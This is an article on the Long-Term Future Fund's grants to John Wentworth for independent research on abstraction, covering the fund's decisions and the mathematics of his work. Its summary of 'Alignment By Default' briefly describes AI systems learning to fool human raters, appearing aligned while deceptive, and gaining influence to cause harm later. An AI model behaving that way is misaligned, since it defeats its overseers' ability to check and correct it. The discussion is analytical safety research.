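# Long-Term Future Fund grants to John Wentworth for independent alignment research

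## The fund, the researcher and the sums paid

John Wentworth is a self-employed researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that made grants to reduce risks from advanced AI and other global catastrophes, paid him $30,000 in November 2019 and $35,000 in April 2021. The money let him work alone on a theory of abstraction, meant to explain which facts about one part of the world still matter far away and why different minds might settle on the same ones. Larger grants followed, but the fund's managers gave fuller public reasons for these two.

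Wentworth works on agent foundations, a branch of alignment research that studies in theory what agents, goals and models of the world are. Researchers in this area doubt that anyone can reliably give an AI system the right goals without knowing what it means for such a system to have a goal. They work mostly with definitions and proofs, whereas much other alignment research involves training and testing existing AI models.

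### How the fund decided

The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, which runs several donation funds for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Donors gave to the fund, and a small group of managers chose the grants. Most of the managers had other jobs. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund when it closed, wrote in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it paid for and only a minority on grants.

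One fund manager usually took the lead on an application, asked for references and sometimes interviewed the applicant. Other managers then scored the application. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the fund had six managers in the round that included Wentworth's $35,000 grant, though not all of them scored every application, and it was also trying out guest managers under close supervision.

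The fund's managers often disagreed. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a $99,330 grant for websites that introduce newcomers to AI safety. The lead manager strongly supported it, two others who examined it in detail doubted that it was good enough, and it passed on a vote. The managers generally leaned towards funding a proposal when one of them was very excited and the rest were more neutral. They reasoned that a few grants produce most of the value, and that one person's enthusiasm is a better sign of such a grant than mild approval from everyone. This approach favours unusual proposals, such as a solo project on the theory of abstraction, but it also relies heavily on one person's judgement. The account dates from 2024, so it is only indirect evidence of how the managers thought in 2019.

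After each round the managers published a payout report listing each grant's recipient, sum and purpose. For many grants, the manager who handled the application added a signed explanation. These could be blunt. In the *July 2021* report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, the manager Evan Hubinger called one $100,000 grant "quite marginal" and described how it might turn out badly. Another manager, Adam Gleave, renewed the funding of Joe Collman, an independent alignment researcher whom the fund had first paid in November 2019, the same month as Wentworth. Gleave thought Collman's ideas valuable but was uneasy that he had finished so little work after several years, and intended to give more weight to concrete output next time.

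The reports are limited as evidence. The managers showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it, which may have softened some of them, and in 2021 they made public reports optional for grantees. The managers also had less and less time to write. The spring 2021 round paid about $1.65 million to 27 grantees. In the eleven months to March 2024, the fund made 141 grants worth $5.4 million, and Zhang and colleagues explained only a handful of them.

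### A researcher without an institution

Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018. He tried several things over the next year, settled on alignment and the theory of agency, and received his first grant in late 2019. He never went to graduate school, although he thought his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme. He described this path in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, posted on 19 November 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. He had written there before leaving his job, and he published most of his later research there and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work.

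Wentworth used "independent" research to mean self-employment and, more broadly, work with no standard agenda, where the researcher must decide which problems matter and how to attack them. Someone who lives on a grant but follows a mentor's plan is self-employed but not independent in this broader sense.

Wentworth argued that alignment researchers do not yet agree on how to frame their problems, let alone how to solve them. He compared the field to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. In such a field, a newcomer with unfamiliar tools may contribute more than another recruit to an existing programme. Wentworth's own tools came from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

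Wentworth accepted that a researcher who shares no framework with readers has to spend a lot of effort explaining the choice of problem and method, both to get useful criticism and to get paid. He did not dwell on a further difficulty, which is that if nobody agrees on how to frame the problem, a funder will also struggle to tell a promising new frame from a dead end.

Wentworth described good working conditions. He was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He said a grant application took about a day to write and typically got an answer in about a month. The second figure seems right, since the fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. He made clear that the day of writing came after the applicant had read into the field, chosen a strategy and posted the reasoning online. His own preparation took about a year, but he guessed that a few months would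 be enough for someone with his background who knew from the start that they wanted to enter the field.

The post also contains Wentworth's summary of how one manager, Oliver Habryka, thought about applications. To get a grant for alignment research, a person usually needed one of the following:

- an application that clearly showed an understanding of the alignment problem and a genuine research strategy, which was rare;
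- a reference from somebody the managers knew and trusted;
- visible work online that showed the same understanding, with LessWrong posts and comments as the main example.

Wentworth expected most newcomers to depend on their online work. He also quoted Habryka as wishing applicants would write as if emailing him about their plans, since many wrote for the general public or imitated academic proposals.

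These criteria require neither a degree nor an employer, which suited Wentworth, but they favour people already known to a small community. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, also ran LessWrong, so applicants who wrote well there did so in view of someone who would judge their applications.

Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly name the field's most important problems, and say how they would solve them, got funding. He warned that this was speculation and that nobody at the fund had endorsed it. The fund also accepted a larger share of applications then than it did later. In the second half of 2021, according to *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022), it accepted 54% of the applications that passed a quick first screening. From May 2023 to March 2024, it accepted under 24% of them.

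### The grants

In the post, Wentworth said he had received "a few" LTFF grants. The third, after those of 2019 and April 2021, was $50,000 for six months of general research. Bergal and colleagues list it in the report that followed July 2021's. It was not strictly LTFF money, since the managers recommended the grant to a private funder. They thought research with such an open brief might stray outside what a charity could pay for. Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, was content with the open brief because Wentworth was by then an experienced researcher. The two 2021 grants total $85,000, but it is unclear how they relate to the $90,000 Wentworth expected to earn, because he gave no breakdown of that figure.

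By this time, Wentworth's reputation was helping other people get grants. In the same report, Habryka approved $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Habryka knew little about Eziz but made the grant because he wanted more people to work with Wentworth.

In September 2022 the LTFF granted Wentworth $180,000 for a year's research on applications of natural abstraction. His earlier grant of $50,000 for six months was equivalent to $100,000 a year. By 2023 the fund's managers commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what they would earn in industry, arguing that much lower pay would drive good researchers into companies. They published no calculation for Wentworth's grant, and its public entry is a single line.

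Aggregated grant lists show another $200,000 from the LTFF in July 2023. This is the least certain of the sums. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it in their report on the period, and refer readers to a separate list for the grants they leave out.

The most recent money came from a different source, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $258,000 for research led by Wentworth. The fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his donations. Its evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity behind LessWrong, receives the money for Wentworth. His research had already received $200,000 of the $258,000 as a "speculation grant", an advance that the fund can award before a round is complete. The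 fund warns that some of its 2025 recommendations may change or never become grants.

| Date | Sum | Who paid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | LTFF | A theory of abstraction |
| April 2021 | $35,000 | LTFF | A test of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind learn the same abstractions |
| Second half of 2021 | $50,000 | A private funder, on the LTFF's recommendation | Six months of general research |
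| September 2022 | $180,000 | LTFF | One year of research on applications of natural abstraction |
| July 2023 | $200,000 | LTFF, according to aggregated lists | No explanation in the fund's report for the period |
| 2025 | $258,000 | Jaan Tallinn, on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation | General support, through Lightcone Infrastructure |

The six sums total $753,000, if the July 2023 figure is right and Tallinn paid the 2025 recommendation in full. The November 2019 and April 2021 grants together make up less than a tenth of that.

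The LTFF has closed. Its managers announced on 11 August 2026 that they were stepping back, and EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund run by a full-time team. Parikh said that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them, and that some of the grants he most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, caused legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. He chose not to pass on the name because he thought the LTFF's record, more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, mostly reflected the judgement of the people who had run it.

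## The 2019 grant: $30,000 for a theory of abstraction

The LTFF dated Wentworth's first grant 22 November 2019. He wrote that he planned to develop a theory of abstraction that would help with embedded agency, and to work from real systems to have "a tight feedback loop". Habryka (2019) listed the grant in the fund's November 2019 report, among grants totaling $466,000 to 15 grantees. Wentworth's $30,000 was close to the average of about $31,000 per grantee.

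### Embedded agency

Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Standard theories of rational choice treat the agent as standing outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. Such an agent knows how its actions affect the environment, can model it in every detail, and never has to think about its own workings. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise without these assumptions. A person or a robot has to rely on a model small enough to fit inside the world it describes, and has to reason about itself as another physical object in that world, whose parts can change and work against one another.

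Before he received the grant, Wentworth argued in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) that most of these problems come down to abstraction. A paper map of New York has no room for the position of every atom in the streets, but people can still use it to work out how far Times Square is from the Met. An agent's model of the world also has to leave almost everything out. Wentworth wanted a theory of what a model can leave out and which questions it can still be used to answer.

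He also wanted the theory to cover decisions. To choose between actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took the ones it ends up rejecting. Wentworth concluded that the agent's simplified model must represent causes, and that the agent must be able to find itself in the model.

Some maps change what they describe. If a traffic app sends every driver down the same quiet road, the road fills up and the prediction fails. Wentworth planned to first solve the simpler case, where the map has no such effect, and expected the solution to show what a good map would be in the harder case. One commenter worried that a theory built without self-reference could rest on simplifications, such as treating beliefs as ordinary probabilities, that might fail once self-reference comes in. Wentworth was more confident that the final answer would look like probability. The definition he later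 published involves no agent and no map that affects what it describes, so it did not settle the disagreement.

Habryka did not explain the "tight feedback loop". Judging by Wentworth's posts, it probably meant checking each definition against systems such as gases and circuits, where physicists and engineers already know which details they can ignore.

### Why the fund approved it

Habryka explained the grant in two sentences. Wentworth had attended the Summer Fellows Program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for work on agent foundations, and had proposed research directions there that excited other MIRI researchers. Several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. He was also posting often on the Alignment Forum, where several leading researchers had commented favourably on his ideas. Habryka called this one of the main reasons for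 the grant.

All of this evidence is about what other people thought of Wentworth and his ideas. Habryka did not assess the theory himself, say how long the money should last or name anything Wentworth should produce. He gave more detail on some other grants in the round. For example, he quoted the plan of Daniel Demski, who also received $30,000 for independent research on agent foundations and intended to spend his first few months finishing a decision theory paper.

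Habryka wrote that internal restructuring and other commitments had kept the managers from explaining the grants as fully as in earlier rounds, and that he planned to give more detailed reasons within a few weeks. In the version of *Long-Term Future Fund* he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2020, he added that he had written every explanation himself, although some reflected more of a consensus among the managers than usual. We can therefore learn little from the two sentences about how closely anyone examined the proposal. They do fit the account of grantmaking that Wentworth later attributed to Habryka, in which a trusted reference or good work online could be enough.

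Readers of the forum version asked why the fund made so many small grants. Habryka answered that larger funders such as Open Philanthropy concentrated on organisations, which left small and early-stage projects short of money. He thought the LTFF should support such projects until they had enough of a track record for a larger funder to judge them.

Before this round, a commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, which covered $415,697 in grants to 13 recipients, wrote that most of the fund's independent AI safety researchers had little or no online presence. The commenter gave five examples of people they would be most excited to fund. Wentworth came first, and the list also included Evan Hubinger, who later became one of the fund's managers.

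The reader suggested several explanations, including that people who wrote online were not applying and that the managers did not follow online discussions closely. Habryka replied that it was mostly a lack of applications, and that he was usually excited when an active online contributor did apply. His colleague Alex Zhu had brought in some of the existing grantees through networking. Jan Kulveit, another participant, pointed out that most alignment researchers posted little on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. He expected Habryka to favour those who posted more, if their research was equally good.

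Nothing in the discussion connects the comment to Wentworth's application, but the comment shows that his posts had impressed someone other than his referees before the fund paid him.

### The definition

Wentworth published *What is Abstraction?* on 6 December 2019, two weeks after the payout date. It was the first of 26 posts in the series *Abstraction 2020*, and he acknowledged the LTFF's grant in the series introduction. Two related posts, *Alignment By Default* (August 2020) and *Chaos Induces Abstractions* (March 2021), are not in the series, so only their dates connect them to the grant. That connection is weaker for *Chaos Induces Abstractions*, which came out 16 months after the payout and less than three weeks before Wentworth announced the project funded by his 2021 grant.

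Most of the series is a log of work in progress. In June 2020, Wentworth wrote a more polished account, *Public Static*, which began with the idea that an abstract model leaves out information but can still be used to answer some set of questions correctly. This condition is too easy to satisfy, because anyone could take an arbitrary model, collect the questions it happens to get right, and call it an abstraction. Wentworth therefore used distance to pick out the questions in advance.

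Wentworth illustrated the idea with a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles in another post in the series, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. The streets a driver takes out of San Francisco affect the route through Los Angeles only by influencing the choice of highway between the two cities and the rough time of arrival. Those two facts summarise everything about the first part of the trip that matters for planning the last.

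To state this exactly, let X be one part of a system, Y a part far away from it, and Z the things near X through which X affects Y. Z is noisy, so most of the detail in X disappears on the way to Y. A summary f(X) is an abstraction of X if, for every Y that is far enough away,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

The left side is the probability of Y for someone who knows everything about X, and the right side is the probability of Y for someone who knows only the summary. If the two are equal, the detail the summary leaves out doesn't help predict anything distant.

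A "summary" that repeats all of X also satisfies this equation. The definition therefore matters only when f(X) can be much smaller than X, and the definition doesn't guarantee this. Wentworth regarded whether f(X) can be that small as an empirical question about the physical world, and it became the subject of his 2021 grant. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as far away, which may mean distant in space, later in time or separated by many intermediate steps.

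Wentworth then extended the definition to many parts at once. If X₁ and X₂ are far apart, and f₁ and f₂ are their summaries, then

P(X₁, X₂ | f₁, f₂) = P(X₁ | f₁) × P(X₂ | f₂).

Someone who already knows both summaries can learn nothing about the remaining details of one part from the remaining details of the other. Wentworth proved that this follows from the first definition, and found it the most useful starting point for his own thinking.

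An agent also needs to know what will happen when it intervenes in a system, so Wentworth considered a causal version. Requiring a summary to work after every possible intervention would be too strict. The ordinary description of a fluid would fail if someone pushed all the molecules in a small region into one corner of it. Wentworth suggested a weaker requirement, that the summary work when someone changes its value and the molecules take up an arrangement compatible with the new value.

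### A gas and a resistor

A gas in a sealed box shows why a small summary might exist. In *Chaos Induces Abstractions*, Wentworth modelled the molecules as billiard balls that bounce without friction. Suppose balls of radius R stand in a line, a distance L apart, and a player's aim is off by a tiny angle Δθ. The first ball hits the next one off-centre by about L × Δθ, which sends that ball off at an angle of about (L/2R) × Δθ. Each further collision multiplies the error by L/2R again. If the balls are ten diameters apart, the error grows tenfold each time, so an error of a billionth of a radian becomes too large to ignore after nine collisions.

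Molecules in a gas collide constantly, and any uncertainty about their positions soon makes it impossible to predict where each one will be. But the collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. Here X is the state of the gas now, Y is its state far in the future, and f(X) consists of those three numbers, which are enough to predict the pressure. For a simple gas of single atoms, the pressure is two-thirds of the energy divided by the volume.

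This example assumes some uncertainty about the gas's initial state. The model's laws are deterministic and reversible, so someone who knew every position and speed with infinite precision could in principle calculate the future exactly, and the three numbers would not fully replace X. Real observers never have such precision. As time passes, the gas's large-scale behaviour depends on ever smaller details of its starting state that nobody has measured.

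Wentworth's second example was a resistor, an electronic component that limits current. He used it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the post that introduced his next project. X is the position and motion of every molecule in the resistor, and Y is a distant part of the same circuit. Engineers summarise the resistor with the equation V = IR, where V is the voltage across it, I is the current through it and R is its resistance. A resistor made of a different material but with the same resistance would have the same effect on the rest of the circuit, because noise between the components wipes out the molecular differences. "Far away" here means distant in space, whereas for the gas it meant later in time.

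Both examples come from physics, where good summaries were already known, and the theory is harder to apply to everyday concepts. One reader of *Chaos Induces Abstractions* gave the example of a document about an ancient event that has left little other evidence. People can sensibly ask whether the document is accurate, even if its accuracy no longer makes any measurable difference to the world. Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems could not account for every human concept. He maintained that his broader definition could, once it included people's models of the world and of one another's models, but he only sketched how it would apply to concepts like accuracy.

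### Alignment by default

Wentworth applied these ideas to AI in *Alignment By Default*. He asked whether developers might get an aligned system just by continuing to scale up existing methods. He gave this about a 10% chance in the short term.

The argument starts with a system that learns only to predict. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, in the sense that it would predict everything they did. But nobody could find the values in it or tell another system to pursue them, because nothing in the simulation would mark which patterns of molecules were the values. Wentworth thought that any model good enough at prediction would contain human values somewhere, and that the hard part was locating them.

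The same difficulty should apply to trees, yet researchers had found neural networks in which a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees. Wentworth explained this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of all the information about a tree that is relevant far away from it. A network has far too little capacity to track molecules, so it has to use such summaries to predict well. He expected "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and human values to be part of the information it contains, much as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in some simple way.

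A system that represents human values does not necessarily pursue them. Developers would still have to train it on data about what people want, such as ratings of its behaviour, which is only a proxy for those values. A system that learned to produce high ratings might learn to fool the raters. Wentworth hoped that if a system already had a concept of human values, it would be easier for it to use that concept than to work out how the developers had collected the data. For this to work, the data would have to be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy to reveal how it was collected. He warned that there might be no data that met both conditions.

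Wentworth gave this stage a 10–20% chance, assuming that the predictive system represented human values simply. Multiplying that by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure. He most expected this stage to fail through deception, with developers trying one approach after another and keeping systems that only looked aligned.

He halved the estimate to about 5% for the long term. People would have to rely on the first aligned system to help align its more powerful successors, and they would have no sure way to check that it was aligned. Wentworth thought that if it was, it would be a better starting point than one that had learned only an approximation of human values or an imitation of human behaviour.

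On the training stage, one commenter argued that a predictive system would also have a concept of what people *say* about their values, and that this concept would fit data based on people's statements better than the values themselves would. Wentworth basically agreed, and gave this as his reason for expecting alignment by default to fail even if his ideas about abstraction were right. A reviewer found the post insightful but too optimistic, because a learning system might also develop hypotheses that deliberately predict well to gain influence and cause harm later. Wentworth partly accepted the concern but thought there were good arguments that it would not be a major problem.

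He also qualified the 70% figure after the reviewer took him to mean that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. Wentworth replied that he was confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less sure about the values, which vary more between cultures. In a later comment he raised his estimate for this narrower claim, together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, to at least 85%. But in the original post he gave the 70% to a simple representation of human values, and the calculation behind the 10% depends on that stronger claim, because a system could share people's concept of a tree without having a simple representation of what they want done with one.

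## The 2021 grant: $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's definition of abstraction left open whether most physical systems have small summaries. His second grant, which the LTFF dated 2 April 2021, was for building tools to find out. The $35,000 was about 2% of that round's $1,650,795 and well below the average grant of about $61,000. Wentworth planned to spend at least six months on the project. If the grant was his salary for six months, it came to $70,000 a year.

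Most of the managers were more enthusiastic about the grant than its size suggests. EA Funds listed it first among three highlights of the round and published its scores. Four of the six managers gave it the maximum score, one gave it a lower score, and one did not score it.

### Hubinger's case for the grant

Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI and was one of three guest managers in the round, wrote the public explanation. Hubinger found the topic promising because understanding abstraction in general would probably help researchers see how AI models work internally, and the hypothesis concerns which abstractions those models use. Hubinger's favourite Wentworth post was "Alignment By Default", which argued that AI systems might come to share human concepts without special effort. Whether this is true matters a great deal for AI safety strategy, but Hubinger did not expect to be swayed much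 by Wentworth's analysis.

That reservation weakens the argument. If the project was unlikely to change even an admirer's mind about the question the post raised, its value had to come mainly from a better general understanding of abstraction. Hubinger took the question's importance as a sign that the work was "pointed in the right direction". That is a reason to favor the topic, but it is little evidence that Wentworth's methods would work, and Hubinger did not discuss them.

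Hubinger would have supported the grant even if the project had not seemed exciting. Hubinger argued that researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" so that they feel comfortable pursuing ideas that other people find less exciting. Hubinger made the same argument in this round for a $3,273 grant to David Reber, who wanted to build a demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen had helped design. Hubinger had mixed feelings about that project but trusted Cohen's record.

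Tenure makes sense if the past work was good, and the evidence for Wentworth's was a series of posts that Hubinger had read and admired. Wentworth himself said that nobody yet had the tools to test the hypothesis behind the most admired of them. A manager who would fund a researcher regardless of the project also has less reason to examine the plan. Later that year, Hubinger went further and recommended the $50,000 grant for general research.

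Hubinger also relied on the opinions of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, who thought highly of Wentworth's work and wanted it to continue. Hubinger considered MIRI researchers good judges of agent foundations, and Garrabrant and Demski knew the subject, having written the survey of embedded agency. The third MIRI researcher Hubinger cited as admiring the work was Hubinger, so the endorsements all came from one organisation, whose researchers had also helped Wentworth get his first grant. They are good evidence that specialists found his ideas interesting, but weaker evidence that researchers with other approaches would have agreed.

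Adam Gleave raised a different concern about Adam Shimi, another grantee in the same round. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation, but Hubinger's mentoring of Shimi, for about an hour a week, reassured him. Hubinger did not discuss the risk of working in isolation for Wentworth.

### Three claims and three tests

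Wentworth published his plan on 6 April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he named the LTFF as the project's funder. He divided the hypothesis into three claims and proposed a type of experiment for each:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away. Wentworth would simulate something realistic in low-level detail and measure how large the summary had to be.
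- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. He would check whether the summaries from such a simulation matched anything a person would recognise.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. He would train AI systems in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, then look for those abstractions inside them.

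In a simulated gas, for example, the first claim would hold if a few numbers were enough to predict distant effects. The second would hold if those numbers were familiar quantities such as energy and volume.

The first two experiments required a practical way to calculate which information survives over a distance. The direct method is to average over all possible values of the noisy variables in between, which takes too long in a large system, so Wentworth planned to start by finding faster algorithms. He would then need a way to check whether an AI system had learned a particular abstraction. After that, he hoped to alternate between training systems and proving theorems about which systems learn which abstractions, though he admitted he did not yet know what the theorems should say.

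The final aim was an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard format. Wentworth would use it on the real world and check whether the abstractions it found were ones people recognise. One reader later observed that such a tool would be useful even if the convergence claim were false, because developers could use it to locate human values and direct an AI system towards them.

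Another reader asked what would count as success or failure. Wentworth had not said how small a summary must be to count as "much" smaller than its system, or how many kinds of mind make a "wide variety". This is understandable at the start of a project, but it meant a disappointing result might not clearly count against the hypothesis.

Some readers doubted the hypothesis itself. One distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that small summaries work well for prediction, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one natural set of them. Wentworth had pointed out that a scientist can predict a sled's speed from about a dozen variables out of billions. The commenter thought this supported only the useful version, while the large benefits for alignment depended on the unique one. As evidence against the unique version, the commenter noted that cultures and academic fields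 divide up the world differently even though people have nearly identical brains.

Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it might not exist. The navigators had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above. The commenter concluded that people's concepts depend on their tasks and tools.

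Wentworth accepted that needs and values affect which abstractions people use. Islanders near the equator, for example, may never form the concept of snow. But he claimed that natural abstractions are discrete, with gaps between them, so two people's intuitive concepts of snow cannot differ by an arbitrarily small amount. He thought this explained how people can learn a word from a few examples. Discreteness would make it easier to identify which concept an AI system is using, but it would not guarantee that the system has the concept developers need.

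### The linear experiment

On 15 April 2021, Wentworth published his first results in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. He had built a random network of 50,000 variables, each equal to a weighted sum of its "parents" (the variables with arrows pointing to it) plus its own random noise, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. He scattered the variables across a flat surface and joined neighbouring ones into a mesh of triangles, so that most pairs were far apart, as in physical space. He suggested picturing a solid object whose parts push and pull on their neighbours while heat jostles them.

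A network like this avoids the slow averaging, because ordinary matrix calculations give exact answers. Let X be the variables in one neighbourhood and Y those in another far away, all with an average of zero. The best prediction of Y from X is

E[Y | X] = C_YX C_XX⁻¹ X,

where C_XX is the table of covariances within X and C_YX is the table of covariances between Y and X. A covariance measures how far two variables rise and fall together. The uncertainty that remains about Y is the same whatever value X takes, so everything X reveals about Y passes through C_YX.

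Each singular value of that table measures the strength of one pattern in which the two neighbourhoods vary together. If only three are above zero, three weighted sums of the variables in X contain all the information in X that is relevant to Y. Those sums are the summary f(X) in Wentworth's definition.

Wentworth first compared neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables. The four largest singular values were about 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001, and from the eighth onwards they were below a billionth. Rounding errors make very small values unreliable, so Wentworth generally trusted only those above about a hundred-millionth of the largest. By that standard the summary needed three variables, or seven at the most generous count.

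He then compared the first neighbourhood with a third one and found at most eight usable values, again probably three. The two strongest patterns in the first neighbourhood were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996, although a summary for predicting a different place could have been completely different. This matches the hypothesis's prediction that one small summary should serve many distant observers. Other runs gave summaries of two to five variables. The method failed mainly when the randomly chosen neighbourhoods were very close together or overlapped.

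The figure of three depends partly on where Wentworth set the cutoff. A commenter on his plan had argued for asking how much each extra variable adds to a prediction, because the gains may shrink without ever reaching zero. The singular values did shrink steeply. In the first comparison, the largest was nearly 5,000 times the second, and a real but extremely weak pattern would have looked like a rounding error. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a few variables account for almost all the shared variation, but it cannot rule out small contributions from others.

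Wentworth also checked whether he had merely rediscovered a trivial summary, the edge of a neighbourhood. The variables on the edge form a Markov blanket, which means that once someone knows their values, the variables inside reveal nothing more about the outside. The edge is therefore always a valid summary, and it is the same one for every distant observer. Wentworth widened a neighbourhood step by step while keeping its centre fixed. The number of edge variables grew but the number of summary variables stayed flat, so something other than the edge was keeping the summary small.

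The results were weaker on Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of variables is equally likely to be linked. Even the most distant variables are only a few steps apart, so little noise comes between them. Summaries needed about 10 or 12 variables and only sometimes matched across distant neighbourhoods. Wentworth thought these graphs were a poor model of the physical world, where influences usually travel through whatever lies in between. When a reader asked about three-dimensional space, Wentworth said he expected the method to work at least as well there as on Erdős–Rényi graphs, but he reported no test.

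Wentworth drew the network's weights from a bell curve with variance 2/3, which put the network at the boundary between two cases where small summaries are unsurprising. If the weights are too small, noise wipes out everything over a distance and the correct summary is empty, and if they are too large, one pattern dominates the network. He reasoned that a system that abstracts well at this critical point should do so everywhere. This was a sensible way to make the test harder, though he did not report results for a range of weights.

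The experiment supports abstractability in one kind of artificial world. It could not test human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network. It also didn't involve any system that learns, although the agreement between distant neighbourhoods gives some reason to expect that observers in different places would find the same summaries useful.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a later LessWrong post, answers for simple Gaussian cases whether two observers could each work out the same summary from what they see. A natural latent is Wentworth's later formal version of a natural abstraction. In the post's example, Alice and Bob watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. Ideally, a shared concept would explain everything their feeds have in common, and each of them could work it out exactly from their own feed. If each feed is a single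 Gaussian variable and noise keeps the correlation between them, ρ, below 1, no informative concept meets both conditions. If a concept explains everything the feeds have in common, each observer lacks at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of information about it. This minimum approaches half a bit as the feeds become nearly identical, but drops to zero when they match exactly.

The same half-bit appears when two people each roll a biased die many times. The bias explains everything their results have in common, but either person could always estimate the bias better by including the other's rolls. Observers can greatly reduce this half-bit shortfall if they accept a concept that doesn't quite explain all of their agreement. So in noisy Gaussian systems, natural abstractions can be good approximations but never perfect.

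The grant probably did not pay for the linear experiment. When a reader asked about its timing, Wentworth said he had run it two or three weeks earlier, before he announced the project, so it took place around the payout date or shortly before. He had expected for months that it would work, and had given a talk containing all the ideas in December 2020.

### Why the method stopped at linear systems

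Wentworth described the next six months in a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He had started with a working proof of concept for linear systems and planned to extend it to more complicated ones, using each experiment to decide what to try next. He would divide a complicated system into small regions and treat it as linear within each. This approach "ran straight into a brick wall" when he applied it to chaotic systems.

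Wentworth believed that a natural abstraction is often exactly the information that chaos leaves intact, such as the energy of a gas. His method therefore had to determine which information chaos destroys, and he hoped to do this by measuring how quickly nearby paths separate within each small region.

A linear approximation can give that rate, but it cannot show which information survives in the long run. A chaotic system leaves any small region, travels a long way, and eventually returns arbitrarily close to where it started, without ever repeating itself exactly. Inside the region, its possible paths may look like nearly parallel lines, and the line it is on looks like a lasting fact about the system. But it may be on a different line each time it returns. Telling whether a quantity really lasts requires following the whole loop, so examining more small regions separately would not have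 helped.

The first results had already suggested this limit. Wentworth had said that the linear method should work directly on physical systems only if they were not chaotic, which in practice meant that most of their movements needed some friction. One reader of the update questioned whether he had to address chaos so soon. Many useful systems are not chaotic, and the original network had no feedback loops, so linear systems with feedback might have been a manageable next step. Wentworth replied that his concern with chaos came before the Telephone Theorem, a later, much more general result that also covers chaotic systems. His reply defended the direction he eventually took but did not show that the intermediate step would have wasted time.

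Without linear approximations, Wentworth also lacked a compact way to write abstractions down. His example was predicting the state of patches of wood in one part of a chair from patches in another. If each patch can be in 10 states, 100 patches have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to list. People manage to think about chairs, so a shorter description must exist. He went back to theory to look for one, borrowing from statistical mechanics, which describes gases by their conserved quantities. In *the plan 2025 update*, he was still asking which format would work for high-level abstractions in general.

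By September 2021, Wentworth had not run any of the three planned tests in the form he had proposed. The linear experiment was a simplified version of the abstractability test, using a random network instead of a realistic simulation. The tests of human-compatibility and convergence were on hold until the algorithms were ready. His later work on convergence consisted of proofs. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts can be translated into another's, provided both make the same predictions.

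The missing tests do not mean that Wentworth neglected the grant's purpose, which was to develop tools. But the main tool was unfinished too. He felt "very close" to a program that could take a detailed simulation and return its natural abstractions. He had a guess about their general mathematical form, but still had to prove the guess, find an efficient algorithm and try it on a simulation.

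## What the research proved and how it was judged

Wentworth's six months of theory produced a theorem, which he published on 31 August 2021 in *Information at a Distance Is Mediated by Deterministic Constraints*. He called it the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The message is usually nonsense by the end, but the last player can often still guess how long it was, because each player passes on its length fairly reliably. Wentworth proved more generally that, over a long enough chain, information survives only if some quantity stays exactly equal from one link to the next.

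### The Telephone Theorem

Suppose someone wants to work out a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Imagine a series of nested closed surfaces around the toaster. Each surface is a Markov blanket, because the toaster can affect the air outside only through the air at the surface. M₀ is the state of the toaster, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the states of the air at each surface, moving outwards.

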